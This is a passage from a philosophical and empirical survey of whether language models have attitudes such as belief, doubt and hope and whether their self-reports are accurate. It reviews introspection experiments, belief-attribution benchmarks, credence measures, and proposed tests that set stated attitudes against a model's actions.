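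On a third reading, the sentence merely continues the text in a likely way. People have written many sober replies to questions about Martians, and plenty of them contain the words "I doubt". On this reading, the model states nothing with the sentence, so the sentence can be judged only as a good or bad prediction, not as sincere or insincere. The words might still happen to be true of the model.

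Every sentence a model writes is a continuation it gave some probability, just as every sentence a person speaks comes from movements of the tongue. So the third reading competes with the other two only if it also rules out doubt in the model as a cause of the words. One model might write "I doubt" because it has a low credence that Martians exist, and another because the user sounded sceptical. An experimenter can tell the models apart only by changing the credence or the user's tone and checking whether the sentence changes too.

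### Moore's paradox and machine assertion

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say, "There is ice at the poles of Mars, but I don't believe that there is." The sentence could be true, since Mars may have ice that the speaker doesn't believe in, and someone else could say the same thing about her without absurdity. On Searle's scheme, the sentence is absurd because she expresses a belief by asserting the first half and denies having that belief in the second.

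A chatbot can produce a very similar sentence: "There is ice at the poles of Mars, but as a language model I have no beliefs." It sounds much less absurd. A reader can treat the first half like an instrument reading, which expresses no belief for the second half to deny. If the model has no beliefs, both halves are true. A reader who does find the sentence absurd is treating the model as something that makes assertions.

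The clash depends on the attitude. "There are intelligent beings on Mars, but I doubt it" is as bad as Moore's sentence. "There are intelligent beings on Mars, but I hope there aren't" and "I fear there are, and there are" are only strange, because they treat something already settled as if it were open. An assertion expresses belief, so it conflicts with doubt, but it doesn't show what the speaker wishes. A model that avoids the first kind of sentence and accepts "There are intelligent beings on Mars, but I wish there weren't" treats the attitude words differently. However, it could have learned this from human writing, in which Moore's sentences are rare outside philosophy, without having any of the attitudes.

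Philosophers disagree about whether machines can assert anything, partly because they disagree about what assertion is. If asserting something means expressing a belief, or at least presenting oneself as having one, then whether a machine can do it depends on the theories of belief already discussed. Others think that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it or withdraw it. A chatbot can do something like this, since it can give reasons when challenged and retract what it said. But a person who asserts falsehoods also risks losing other people's trust, or a job, and it is unclear what a chatbot could lose. Developers may retrain a model that misleads people, but it is also debatable whether this holds the model to account or only replaces it with a different one.

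A third possibility is that the company asserts things through the chatbot, as an airline does through a recorded announcement. This works for "Your flight is late" but works badly for self-reports, because nobody at the company needs to have a view about Martians, and the "I" in "I doubt" doesn't refer to the company.

If models can't assert, then a model that produces the sentence "I doubt that there are intelligent beings on Mars" isn't making a statement about itself, though the words might still be true of it. The sentence could also express a doubt, just as a dog's whining expresses fear without asserting anything.

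### Answering by thinking about Mars

Gareth Evans observed that someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the same things as someone who is asked whether there will be one. She thinks about armies and treaties and doesn't examine her own mind. Philosophers call this feature of belief *transparency*. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, mention it as one of several accounts of self-knowledge, and cite the philosopher Alex Byrne for the idea of a transparent procedure. For a belief about Mars, it would go like this:

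1. Someone asks, "Do you believe that there is ice at the poles of Mars?"
2. Consider whether there is ice at the poles of Mars.
3. If the answer is yes, say "I believe that there is."

The procedure is very unlikely to produce a false report when the person using it has beliefs. If she concludes at the second step that there is ice on Mars, she now believes it, so her report of that belief is true even if there is no ice.

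A model could follow the procedure without any inner monitoring, by working out its answer to the question about Mars and putting "I believe that" in front. The report is true if whatever produced the answer is a belief, but the model would give the same report if it weren't. So when a model answers in this way, "I believe that there is ice" is no better evidence of a belief than "There is ice".

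Reporting doubt takes a further step. Thinking about Mars may show that the evidence for Martians is poor, but to get from that fact about the evidence to "I doubt it", a model needs a rule such as *if the evidence for p is poor, say that you doubt p*. The rule gives true reports only if the model's credence follows its assessment of the evidence. It would miss the doubt of a nervous passenger who knows the safety figures and still doubts that the plane will land. It also fails to distinguish someone who has considered p and come to doubt it from someone who has never had a view, since neither finds good evidence for p. A model may also state its confidence as a number, but behavioural tests are needed to establish whether that number measures its credence.

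A model can learn almost nothing about whether it hopes there is life on Mars by thinking about whether there is, although it can rule out hope if life there is certain or impossible. It could also consider whether life there would be good, and use the rule *if p would be good and might be so, say that you hope p*. But a model can gather from human writing that finding life on Mars would be wonderful, and write "I hope" without desiring anything. The two sisters waiting for news of the climber would also agree about what would be good and what is possible, although one hopes and the other despairs.

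Supposing is the hardest case, because no fact about Mars bears on whether someone is supposing that it is inhabited. A person usually knows because she decided to suppose it, or because she remembers what argument she is in the middle of. A model can find the words "suppose that" earlier in the conversation and report the supposition, but so could anyone else who read the conversation. If a model supposed something without writing it down, it would need some access to its own states to report this.

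### What an accurate report has to depend on

A self-report can be accurate by luck, or because the model learned the right words in training. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) therefore define a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

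Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two exchanges with Google's Gemini models from late 2024. In one, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They think the most likely explanation is that the model was mimicking the way people describe their writing, and they recommend treating such replies as role play. This is the third reading of a self-report, in which the description continues the text as a poet might have.

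The other exchange concerned *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software chooses tokens. The model has no direct access to the setting. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and to judge from that sentence whether the temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At a high setting it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". It wasn't always right. When it was, the setting had affected the style of the sentence, which had affected the answer, so Comșa and Shanahan count the report as a minimal case of introspection.

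A model could report a doubt in the same indirect way. It might notice that it had just told some settlers to bring their own water and conclude that it doubts there is ice. People sometimes learn what they think by hearing themselves say it. But a user with the transcript could draw the same conclusion, so the model's report would give her little new evidence.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard, which excludes the temperature report. He lists four criteria:

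- *Accuracy*: the description of the internal state is correct.
- *Grounding*: if the state had been different, the description would have been different too.
- *Internality*: the state doesn't affect the description only by way of text that the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the state *as* a state of its own, and doesn't merely translate it into words.

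To illustrate the last criterion, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it so that it tends to output the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". The answer is correct, but the model recognised nothing about itself before it finished the sentence.

The criteria apply differently to the first two readings of "I doubt". If a doubt directly causes a model to write the words, the sentence can express the doubt even if the model doesn't represent itself as doubting. The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, matters when the sentence is a statement by the model about itself. Lindsey says that he does not demonstrate this kind of representation directly, though he designed some of his experiments to provide indirect evidence of it.

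### Models that predict their own answers

One test of self-knowledge is whether a model knows something about itself that an equally well-informed outsider doesn't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models what they would do in hypothetical situations. One question was what the second letter of the model's answer would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". Other questions were whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt not used in training. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

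Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which concerned hypothetical questions. GPT-4o's self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which suggests that they partly adjusted to the change.

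Binder and colleagues suspect that a model makes these predictions by *self-simulation*, in which it internally works out that it would answer "Fuji" and then reads off the second letter. This resembles Evans's procedure, because the model answers a question about itself by doing the task the question is about. Self-simulation also fits some of the failures. When models had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than guessing the most common answer, and a review is probably too long to simulate before answering. Singh and colleagues accept that simulating an answer can give a model access that an outsider lacks, but point out that simulation doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

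None of these questions was directly about an attitude. A preference for the option that makes more money comes fairly close to one, but the model only had to predict which option it would pick, not say whether it wanted the money. The researchers also tested whether models could predict that they would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", which is somewhat related to how firmly they hold the answer. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared in this test. Llama predicted whether it would change its own answer with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would with 76.5%.

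Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that comparisons like Binder's need another control. A model might predict itself best because the other models are less like it, in which case a nearly identical model should predict it equally well. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without further training. Some were versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

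They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure for sentences S₁ and S₂ was

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. For the other measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers, averaging over both orders of presentation. If model A has special access to its own preferences, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model B.

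Song and colleagues found no such advantage once they accounted for similarity. The models mostly answered correctly by both measures, but the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. They found the same result in a second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was nonsense and neither word was right. They acknowledge that larger closed models or a different setting might still show an effect.

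The study examines how well a model's judgements about language match the probabilities it uses to produce language. These probabilities aren't credences, and preferring one string to another isn't an attitude to a proposition. Still, the result weakens the common assumption that a model's good answers draw on the relevant internal states. A model may answer questions about grammar well without using the states that govern its own grammar, and it may give sensible answers about its doubts without drawing on any actual doubts.

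### Injected concepts

Lindsey tried a more direct method, in which he changed a model's internal state and asked the model about the change. To obtain a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*. He then added a multiple of it to the activations *h* at one layer while the model was reading a new prompt:

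h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected something, named the right concept, and said so before it mentioned the concept. A model that had already mentioned the concept might have inferred the injection from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The production models Lindsey tested never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was plainly "no".

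So what Lindsey put in sometimes affected what the model reported. But "bread" is a concept, not a proposition, so it can't be believed or doubted. Naming the word correctly didn't require the model to report whether it believed, doubted, supposed or hoped anything about bread. The later studies that use this method have the same limitation, and most of them also cast doubt on how far models can identify even the concept.

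Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, excluding incoherent replies, Qwen reported detecting an injection on 53.9% of trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept on more than 14% of trials at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses, and the rest also tended to be common, pleasant words for concrete things, regardless of the injected concept.

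They conclude that the models can detect *that* something has happened without identifying *what*, and two further results support this. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. Its correct guesses also came later in its replies than its wrong ones. At one layer, the right word first appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for a wrong guess. We would expect this if the model had not identified the concept at the start and the injection gradually pushed its writing towards it.

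The models were also easy to mislead. In one setting where detection worked well, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains. Even so, an experimenter who gets a "yes" from Qwen in that setting has to allow for its tendency to say "yes" to absurd questions.

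Other replications had similar results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B can detect concept injections made only during the first turn of the conversation. But a document about introspection reduced Llama's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while such information had the opposite effect on Qwen-32B. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also describes models as far more reliable at detecting interventions than at identifying them, and warns that an intervention can itself make a model more likely to say yes.

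In Lindsey's design, every injection makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that its state is unusual without recognizing an injection. To distinguish these two abilities, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result. But when the researchers asked them to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and nothing unusual, neither could reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "nothing unusual".

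Singh and colleagues also argue that even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model achieved it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a layer grew too large. Its report would be accurate and would depend on the right internal state, but the program wouldn't represent that state as its own in any interesting sense. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but someone who only wants to know whether to trust the report could reply that a smoke alarm is also useful without understanding smoke. That reply works less well for self-reports of doubt, because a smoke alarm detects only one thing, while a model would have to distinguish doubt from several similar attitudes.

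*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) exam
ines a version of the experiment in which the model reads nine numbered sentences and has to say which one the researchers disturbed. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The researchers compared the model's answers with those of a probe at several stages in the training of the open model OLMo 3 32B.

| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
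|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was therefore in the activations long before the model could report it. Some of it was there before any training, when the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The released model named the right sentence only 37.7% of the time when the researchers disturbed it at layer 6 instead of layer 0. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the disturbance leaves an easily read trace, so a model that learns to report the disturbance's location need not be able to report much else about itself.

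This result affects what we can infer about attitudes from self-reports. If a model can't report whether it is doubting or supposing, the difference might still be present in its activations. A model's ability to report where something changed also doesn't show that it could say what kind of change it was.

### Intentions and conflicting beliefs

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing reports of an attitude, in this case intention. He asked Claude to say the first word that came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often said that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason.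 Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect.

To mean to say something is to have an intention, so in this experiment the model was reporting which attitude it had. Lindsey interprets the result as Claude checking its earlier activations for something like a plan to say the word. But Claude may only be checking whether the concept was active. In that case it would call a word intended whenever it already had that word "in mind", even if it had been trying to avoid it, and it would be inferring the attitude from the content. The experiment can't easily distinguish these two explanations, because Lindsey took his patterns from moments when the model was about to talk about the word. The pattern for "bread" may therefore include part of an intention to say "bread" as well as the concept.

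A useful variation would compare two conditions in which Claude has the word "bread" in mind. In the first it would be about to say the word, and in the second it would have been told to think about the word without saying it. If Claude accepted the forced reply as intended only in the first condition, it would be distinguishing an intention from a mere thought. Lindsey's own work suggests that this is feasible. He found that models represent a word more strongly when told to think about it while copying an unrelated sentence, and that in Opus 4.1 this representation fades before the last layer, so the word needn't affect what the model writes.

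Singh and colleagues discuss a study by Steinmetz Yalon and others that is explicitly about beliefs. The researchers took facts the model had learned, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and contradicted them in the prompt, for instance by claiming that the capital is Rome. They measured the relative strength of the two answers inside the model, sorted the results into three groups, and showed the model examples labelled by group. They took the model's ability to label new examples as evidence that it could introspect on its beliefs.

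Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the numbers with which the model first encodes two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers never saw the rest of the prompt, so they had no information about the conflict, yet they did at least as well as the models. For the strength of the learned answer, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time and a classifier 57%. The label could apparently be predicted from the names alone, perhaps because some places appear in text more often than others. Even without this flaw, the study would only have tested whether a model can identify which of two *contents* prevails. It didn't test whether the model believed the prevailing content or was accepting it for the sake of the conversation, which is natural when a user insists that the capital of France is Rome.

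### Which states a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on what a model can report. They start by noting that people are aware of only a little of what goes on in their brains. We can say what ingredients we plan to buy, but not how we keep our balance. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the researchers found something similar in a language model, which can report part of its activity in a band of middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues drew on a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available throughout the brain.

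Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the human counterpart of such a workspace as activity that people can put into words, control and use in deliberate reasoning. If language models have something similar, it would help explain why they can report some of their states and not others, and it would suggest which states experimenters should examine. For a model to report truthfully, by introspection, that it doubts there is ice on Mars, the states it can report would have to include information about the doubt as well as about Mars and ice.

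Finding a representation of doubt there wouldn't be enough to show that the model itself doubts, because a model writing about Anna's doubt also has to represent doubt in a form it can put into words. A model's own doubt might instead show up in how it uses the proposition about Martians, without the concept of doubt being active at all. Similarly, someone checking her pockets for her keys doubts that she left them at home, but she may not be thinking about doubt.

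### An experiment on doubting and supposing

A direct test would hold the text fixed, change the model's attitude to a proposition, and check whether the model's report changes to match. Doubting and supposing would be good attitudes to compare, because transparency doesn't help one tell whether one is supposing something. The methods already described provide most of what this test needs.

1. Choose a few hundred propositions that have nothing to do with Mars. Lead the model to doubt each of them, for example by giving it weak testimony, and in separate conversations lead it to suppose them, for example by starting a proof by contradiction. Avoid the words "doubt" and "suppose". The average difference between its activations in the two cases is a candidate pattern for the difference in attitude.
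2. Add the pattern while the model considers new propositions, and check what it does with them. If it is supposing that there is ice on Mars, it should draw conclusions from the ice within an argument and leave the ice out of its actual plans. If it is doubting, it should look for evidence and object when someone else relies on the ice.
3. Show the model two plain sentences, "There is ice at the poles of Mars" and "It will rain in Lisbon tomorrow". Add the pattern for doubting or for supposing at one of them. Ask which sentence the change concerns, and whether the model is doubting it or supposing it. Score the two answers separately.

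Guessing would get each answer right half the time. Given Rubin's results, we should expect a model to do well on the first question. If it picked the right sentence in 90% of trials and the right attitude in 50%, it would have shown that it can tell which content the change affected, but not which attitude it has towards that content. A model could also correctly report that it was doubting something but be unable to identify what, as when Qwen detected injections but said "apple".

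The experiment would need several controls. The pattern for doubt might just make the word "doubt" more likely, as in Lindsey's example about love, so the model should answer with letters whose meanings change from trial to trial. The researchers should also inject a pattern from stories in which somebody else doubts. If this makes the model report a doubt of its own just as often, it can't distinguish a doubt it has from one it represents. They should also include trials like those of Singh and colleagues, which prompt the model to be sceptical without changing its activations.

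The second step is the most likely to fail. If it does, the researchers can't say they changed an attitude, and the model might accurately report some other difference, such as a change of tone. Findings about injected doubt may also not apply to ordinary doubt, since Lindsey concedes that injection puts models in a situation unlike anything in their training or normal use.

If a model failed, developers could probably train it to give the right answers, but it might then learn only to recognise the two patterns in the training examples. To find out, the researchers could train it to report doubting and supposing, then test it on hoping, explaining the letters but giving no examples. A model that had only memorised the two patterns would have to guess.

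## Behavioural tests of stated beliefs, doubts and hopes

An experimenter can also compare what a model says about its attitudes with what it does. If it writes "I doubt that there is ice at the landing site" and then sends settlers there without water, either the report was wrong or the doubt had no effect on its plans. The comparison assumes that the model uses words like "believe" and "doubt" with their ordinary meanings. The experimenter can check this by testing how the model interprets those words in text it reads.

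### How models read other people's attitudes

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a 13,000-question test called KaBLE by putting 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half false, into each of 13 tasks. In one task the user writes, "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes even when p is false, because the question is about what the user believes. Models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when p was true and 54.4% when it was false. They were right more often, about 81% of the time, when the false belief was another person's.

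The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on the user's true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models averaged 62.6% on the user's false beliefs but 95% on a third person's. So they can usually tell that someone believes p even though p is false, but they have more trouble when that person is the user, perhaps because developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes.

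Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found the same weakness in ten open models, some of them from 2026, and showed that it depends on the attitude word. For each of 18 expressions, they subtracted the models' accuracy on false claims from their accuracy on true claims. The difference was 50 points for "I vaguely remember that p", 28 for "I believe that p" and −14 for "I seriously doubt that p". When a user seriously doubted that p, the models confirmed her doubt 69.1% of the time if p was false and 54.4% if p was true.

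A model would show both patterns if it checked whether p is true and then answered whether the attitude fits the facts, instead of whether the user has it. When p is false, it would tend to say "no" to "Do I believe that p?" and "yes" to "Do I doubt that p?" If this is right, the difference should mostly disappear for hope, since a hope isn't mistaken when p is false. Nguyen and Salim did not include "I hope that p" among their expressions, so this prediction is untested.

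An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm a belief but confuse the task with another one. Millière and Buckner point out more generally that poor performance on a test doesn't always show a lack of the underlying competence, because something unrelated may get in the way. The question is also strange, because someone who asks whether she believes what she has just said she believes probably wants something else, and a model could reasonably guess that she wants a fact-check.

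In the original KaBLE question about the user, the attitude is always belief and only the statement changes. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the words fixed and changes what the speaker is doing with them. In its stories, Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one version, she sincerely asserts the whole sentence. In the other, a teacher has asked her to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, so only the second half is her own view. The researchers asked 12 models whether what Robin said made sense.

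Reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, "The side gate is closed, but that's okay", the share rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively. The models therefore seem to respond to whether a speaker is committed to a content, as well as to the content itself.

However, they may do so by recalling a rule. Some of the models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what they would say in various situations. The models answered that if they had evidence for p but didn't believe it, they would assert that p was false. Yet when someone else said "p, but I don't believe that", they interpreted her as being in that same situation. A model can evidently contain a good deal of information about how people express attitudes without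 applying it consistently to itself.

### Three ways to measure a credence

To test whether a model relies on p as much as it should, an experimenter needs to know how likely the model takes p to be. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish three measures that researchers use and object to each. Their example is the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

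The simplest method is to ask for *stated confidence*. The experimenter asks, "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and if the model answers "75%", she records a credence of 0.75. Keeling and Street object that the software picks its answer by weighted random sampling, so whether the number matches the credence is partly a matter of chance. The model might have answered "90%" on another draw. This is a good reason not to trust a single answer. But people's reports also vary from one occasion to the next, and an experimenter who asks a hundred times can see where the answers cluster.

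She might instead measure *consistency*. If she asks who directed the film in 100 separate conversations and the model names Fincher in 95 of them, she infers a credence of about 0.95. The trouble is that the proportion depends on settings that the user chooses. A model gives each possible next token a score *x*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

P(token *k*) = exp(*x*ₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / T),

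where T is the temperature. Suppose, to invent an example, that "Yes" has a score of 1, "No" has a score of 0, and no other token has a chance. At a temperature of 1 the model says "Yes" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it says so 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62% of the time. Nothing in the weights has changed, so it is hard to believe that the model's credence has. Some software also discards unlikely tokens before the draw. If it keeps only the likeliest tokens, stopping once their combined probability passes 0.7, this model says "Yes" every time.

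Keeling and Street allow that a temperature of 1 with no discarding may be a natural choice, because developers typically train models at that temperature. They still object that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the spread of answers match the credence. There is also reason to expect a mismatch. A sensible person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film will say "Fincher" every time someone asks, because it is her best answer, and the consistency measure would then put her credence at 100%.

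The third measure uses *token probabilities* directly. The experimenter writes "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or False?" and reads off the probability the model assigns to "True". Keeling and Street see the bridging problem here, since the probability of a token isn't a credence in a proposition. The model might divide its probability between "True", "Yes" and "Correct", for example, and it might respond differently to the same question in German.

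With one-word answers, a temperature of 1 and no discarding, the proportion of each answer must approach its token probability as the number of trials grows, so agreement between consistency and token probabilities isn't independent evidence that either is right. Agreement with stated confidence as well would be more informative, because the model could output "75%" without "True" having a probability of 0.75.

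### What incoherent answers show

Suppose a model states a credence of 0.70 that there is ice at the landing site. In a new conversation, the experimenter asks how likely it is that there is *no* ice there, and the model gives 0.45. If the model treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if there is ice and 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 if there isn't.

| | If there is ice | If there is no ice |
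|---|---|---|
| Ticket on ice | 1 | 0 |
| Ticket on no ice | 0 | 1 |
| Total received | 1 | 1 |
| Total paid | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Loss | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The model loses 0.15 whatever Mars is like. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. A subject can avoid this one only if its credences in p and not-p add up to 1.

The two answers show that the model doesn't have a single, perfectly coherent credence that it reports accurately both times, but it may still have a credence. People also give probabilities that add up to more than 1, particularly when they consider each possibility on its own, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. The model might have a stable credence of about 0.6 and report it badly. Or, if each conversation has its own subject, two subjects might each have a coherent credence. The experimenter could rule out this second explanation by asking both questions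 in one conversation, but then the model may subtract its first answer from 1, which would make it look coherent even if it had no view about Martian ice.

Ascribing beliefs still requires some standard of coherence. In a post on whether language models have beliefs, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder points out that we could make any behaviour rational by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and desires to the system. If a model's answers to one question did not help us predict its answers to related ones, there would be no point in ascribing beliefs to it. The size of the incoherence therefore matters. A model whose pairs of answers nearly always add up to between 0.95 and 1.05 is much easier to treat as a believer than one whose sums range from 0.3 to 1.8.

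Credences should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests this in games where a player has to guess something hidden, such as an opponent's card. If *b* is the player's credence, *z* and *z′* are two possible cards, and *o* is what the opponent has just done, Bayes' rule requires that

log [*b*new(*z*) / *b*new(*z′*)] − log [*b*old(*z*) / *b*old(*z′*)] = log [P(*o* given *z*) / P(*o* given *z′*)].

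For example, if an ace and a two seemed equally likely, and the opponent's bet is four times as likely with an ace as with a two, the odds should move to four to one and the credence in the ace to 0.8. The study measures how well the changes in a model's credences correlate with the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. A high correlation shows that the model responds to evidence in proportion to its strength, though it may respond too little. A model that always moved half as far as it should in log odds, which in this example means to two to one, would have a perfect correlation.

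### A crossed test of attitude and content

A model's stated probabilities cannot show whether it hopes for something, even if they are coherent. To test for hope, an experimenter has to vary the attitude and the content independently, as Husserl did with his example of intelligent beings on Mars, and see whether the model's behaviour changes with each.

Suppose a model organises events for an office and can look things up, send messages and spend from a budget. The experimenters choose three propositions: that the caterer will arrive by noon, that the projector works, and that the guest speaker will come. For each proposition p, they write three backgrounds without attitude words. The first gives strong evidence for p, the second gives weak evidence, and the third gives mixed evidence but makes clear that the event would go much better if p were true. They expect the model to affirm p in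 the first background, doubt it in the second and hope for it in the third.

At the end of each of the nine conversations, the experimenters make two copies of it. They ask the model about its attitudes to p in one copy and ask it to continue the work in the other. Neither copy has access to what the other wrote, so the model can't act in a certain way just to be consistent with its answers. Nobody could do this with a human subject, because a person who has answered the question can't then do the work without having heard it.

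| Attitude reported in one copy | Relying on p in the other | Checking p | Acting to bring p about |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I affirm that p" | Makes no other arrangement | Rarely | Rarely, because it treats p as settled |
| "I doubt that p" | Makes another arrangement | Often if it is undecided, less if it is nearly sure that p is false | Only if it also wants p |
| "I hope that p" | Makes another arrangement if failure would be costly | Sometimes | Often, if it has the means |

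The attitudes are compatible, since the model could doubt that the speaker will come and still hope that she will. The experimenters should therefore ask about each attitude separately and score each kind of conduct separately.

They can make the predictions about doubt more exact by attaching costs. Let *c* be the model's credence that the speaker will come. Having no speaker would cost the event 100, booking a substitute costs 30, and a call to find out whether she is coming costs 5. The expected costs are

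- 100 × (1 − *c*) for relying on her;
- 30 for booking the substitute at once; and
- 5 + 30 × (1 − *c*) for calling, and then booking the substitute only if she isn't coming.

With a credence of 0.98 that she will come, the expected losses are 2 for relying on her, 30 for booking the substitute and 5.6 for calling first, so the model should rely on her. With a credence of 0.5 they are 50, 30 and 20, so it should call. With a credence of 0.05 they are 95, 30 and 33.5, so it should book the substitute without calling. A model that writes "I doubt that she will come" may be undecided or nearly sure that she won't, and whether it calls or books the substitute can show which.

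If the model checks whatever it says it doubts, whether that is a caterer, a projector or a speaker, then doubt has the same effect on different contents. If it checks the projector in all three backgrounds, the content alone may explain its behaviour, since event organisers usually check projectors. If it checks on the caterer when it reports doubt but never checks on the speaker, the result would be more puzzling, and the experimenters would have found two habits rather than a general state of doubt.

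Even a perfect pattern wouldn't show that a single state causes both behaviours. The weak evidence might lead one copy to say "I doubt" and the other to make the phone call through separate processes. A dispositionalist would still attribute the doubt, because on her view the doubt is the tendency to do both. A representationalist would want to look inside the model for a common cause.

### Stated probabilities against choices

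Researchers have run something like the belief part of this test. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gave models medical cases, asked how likely a disease was, and compared the answers with the models' decisions. It checks two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: among cases with the same stated probability, the model's decision should not depend on whether the patient actually has the disease.
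- *Monotonicity*: the higher the stated probability, the more often the model should act as if the patient is ill.

Sufficiency is the less obvious of the two. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.30 that each of 200 patients has a disease. If it treats 60 of the 100 patients who turn out to be ill but only 40 of the 100 who turn out to be well, its decisions draw on information about the patients that 0.30 leaves out. So 0.30 can't fully summarize how likely the model takes the disease to be.

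The paper proves that both conditions hold if and only if the decisions could come from an agent with some set of preferences, and some randomness, that uses the stated probability as its credence. The proof makes no assumption about what those preferences are, so unusual preferences could not explain a model's failure on the test. This partly avoids the problem of the rover, where an interpreter couldn't infer a belief without knowing what the model wanted.

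Models frequently satisfied monotonicity but often failed the sufficiency condition. The strongest models' failures were small. The study concludes that stated probabilities are imperfect but informative, and that researchers should check them in each case.

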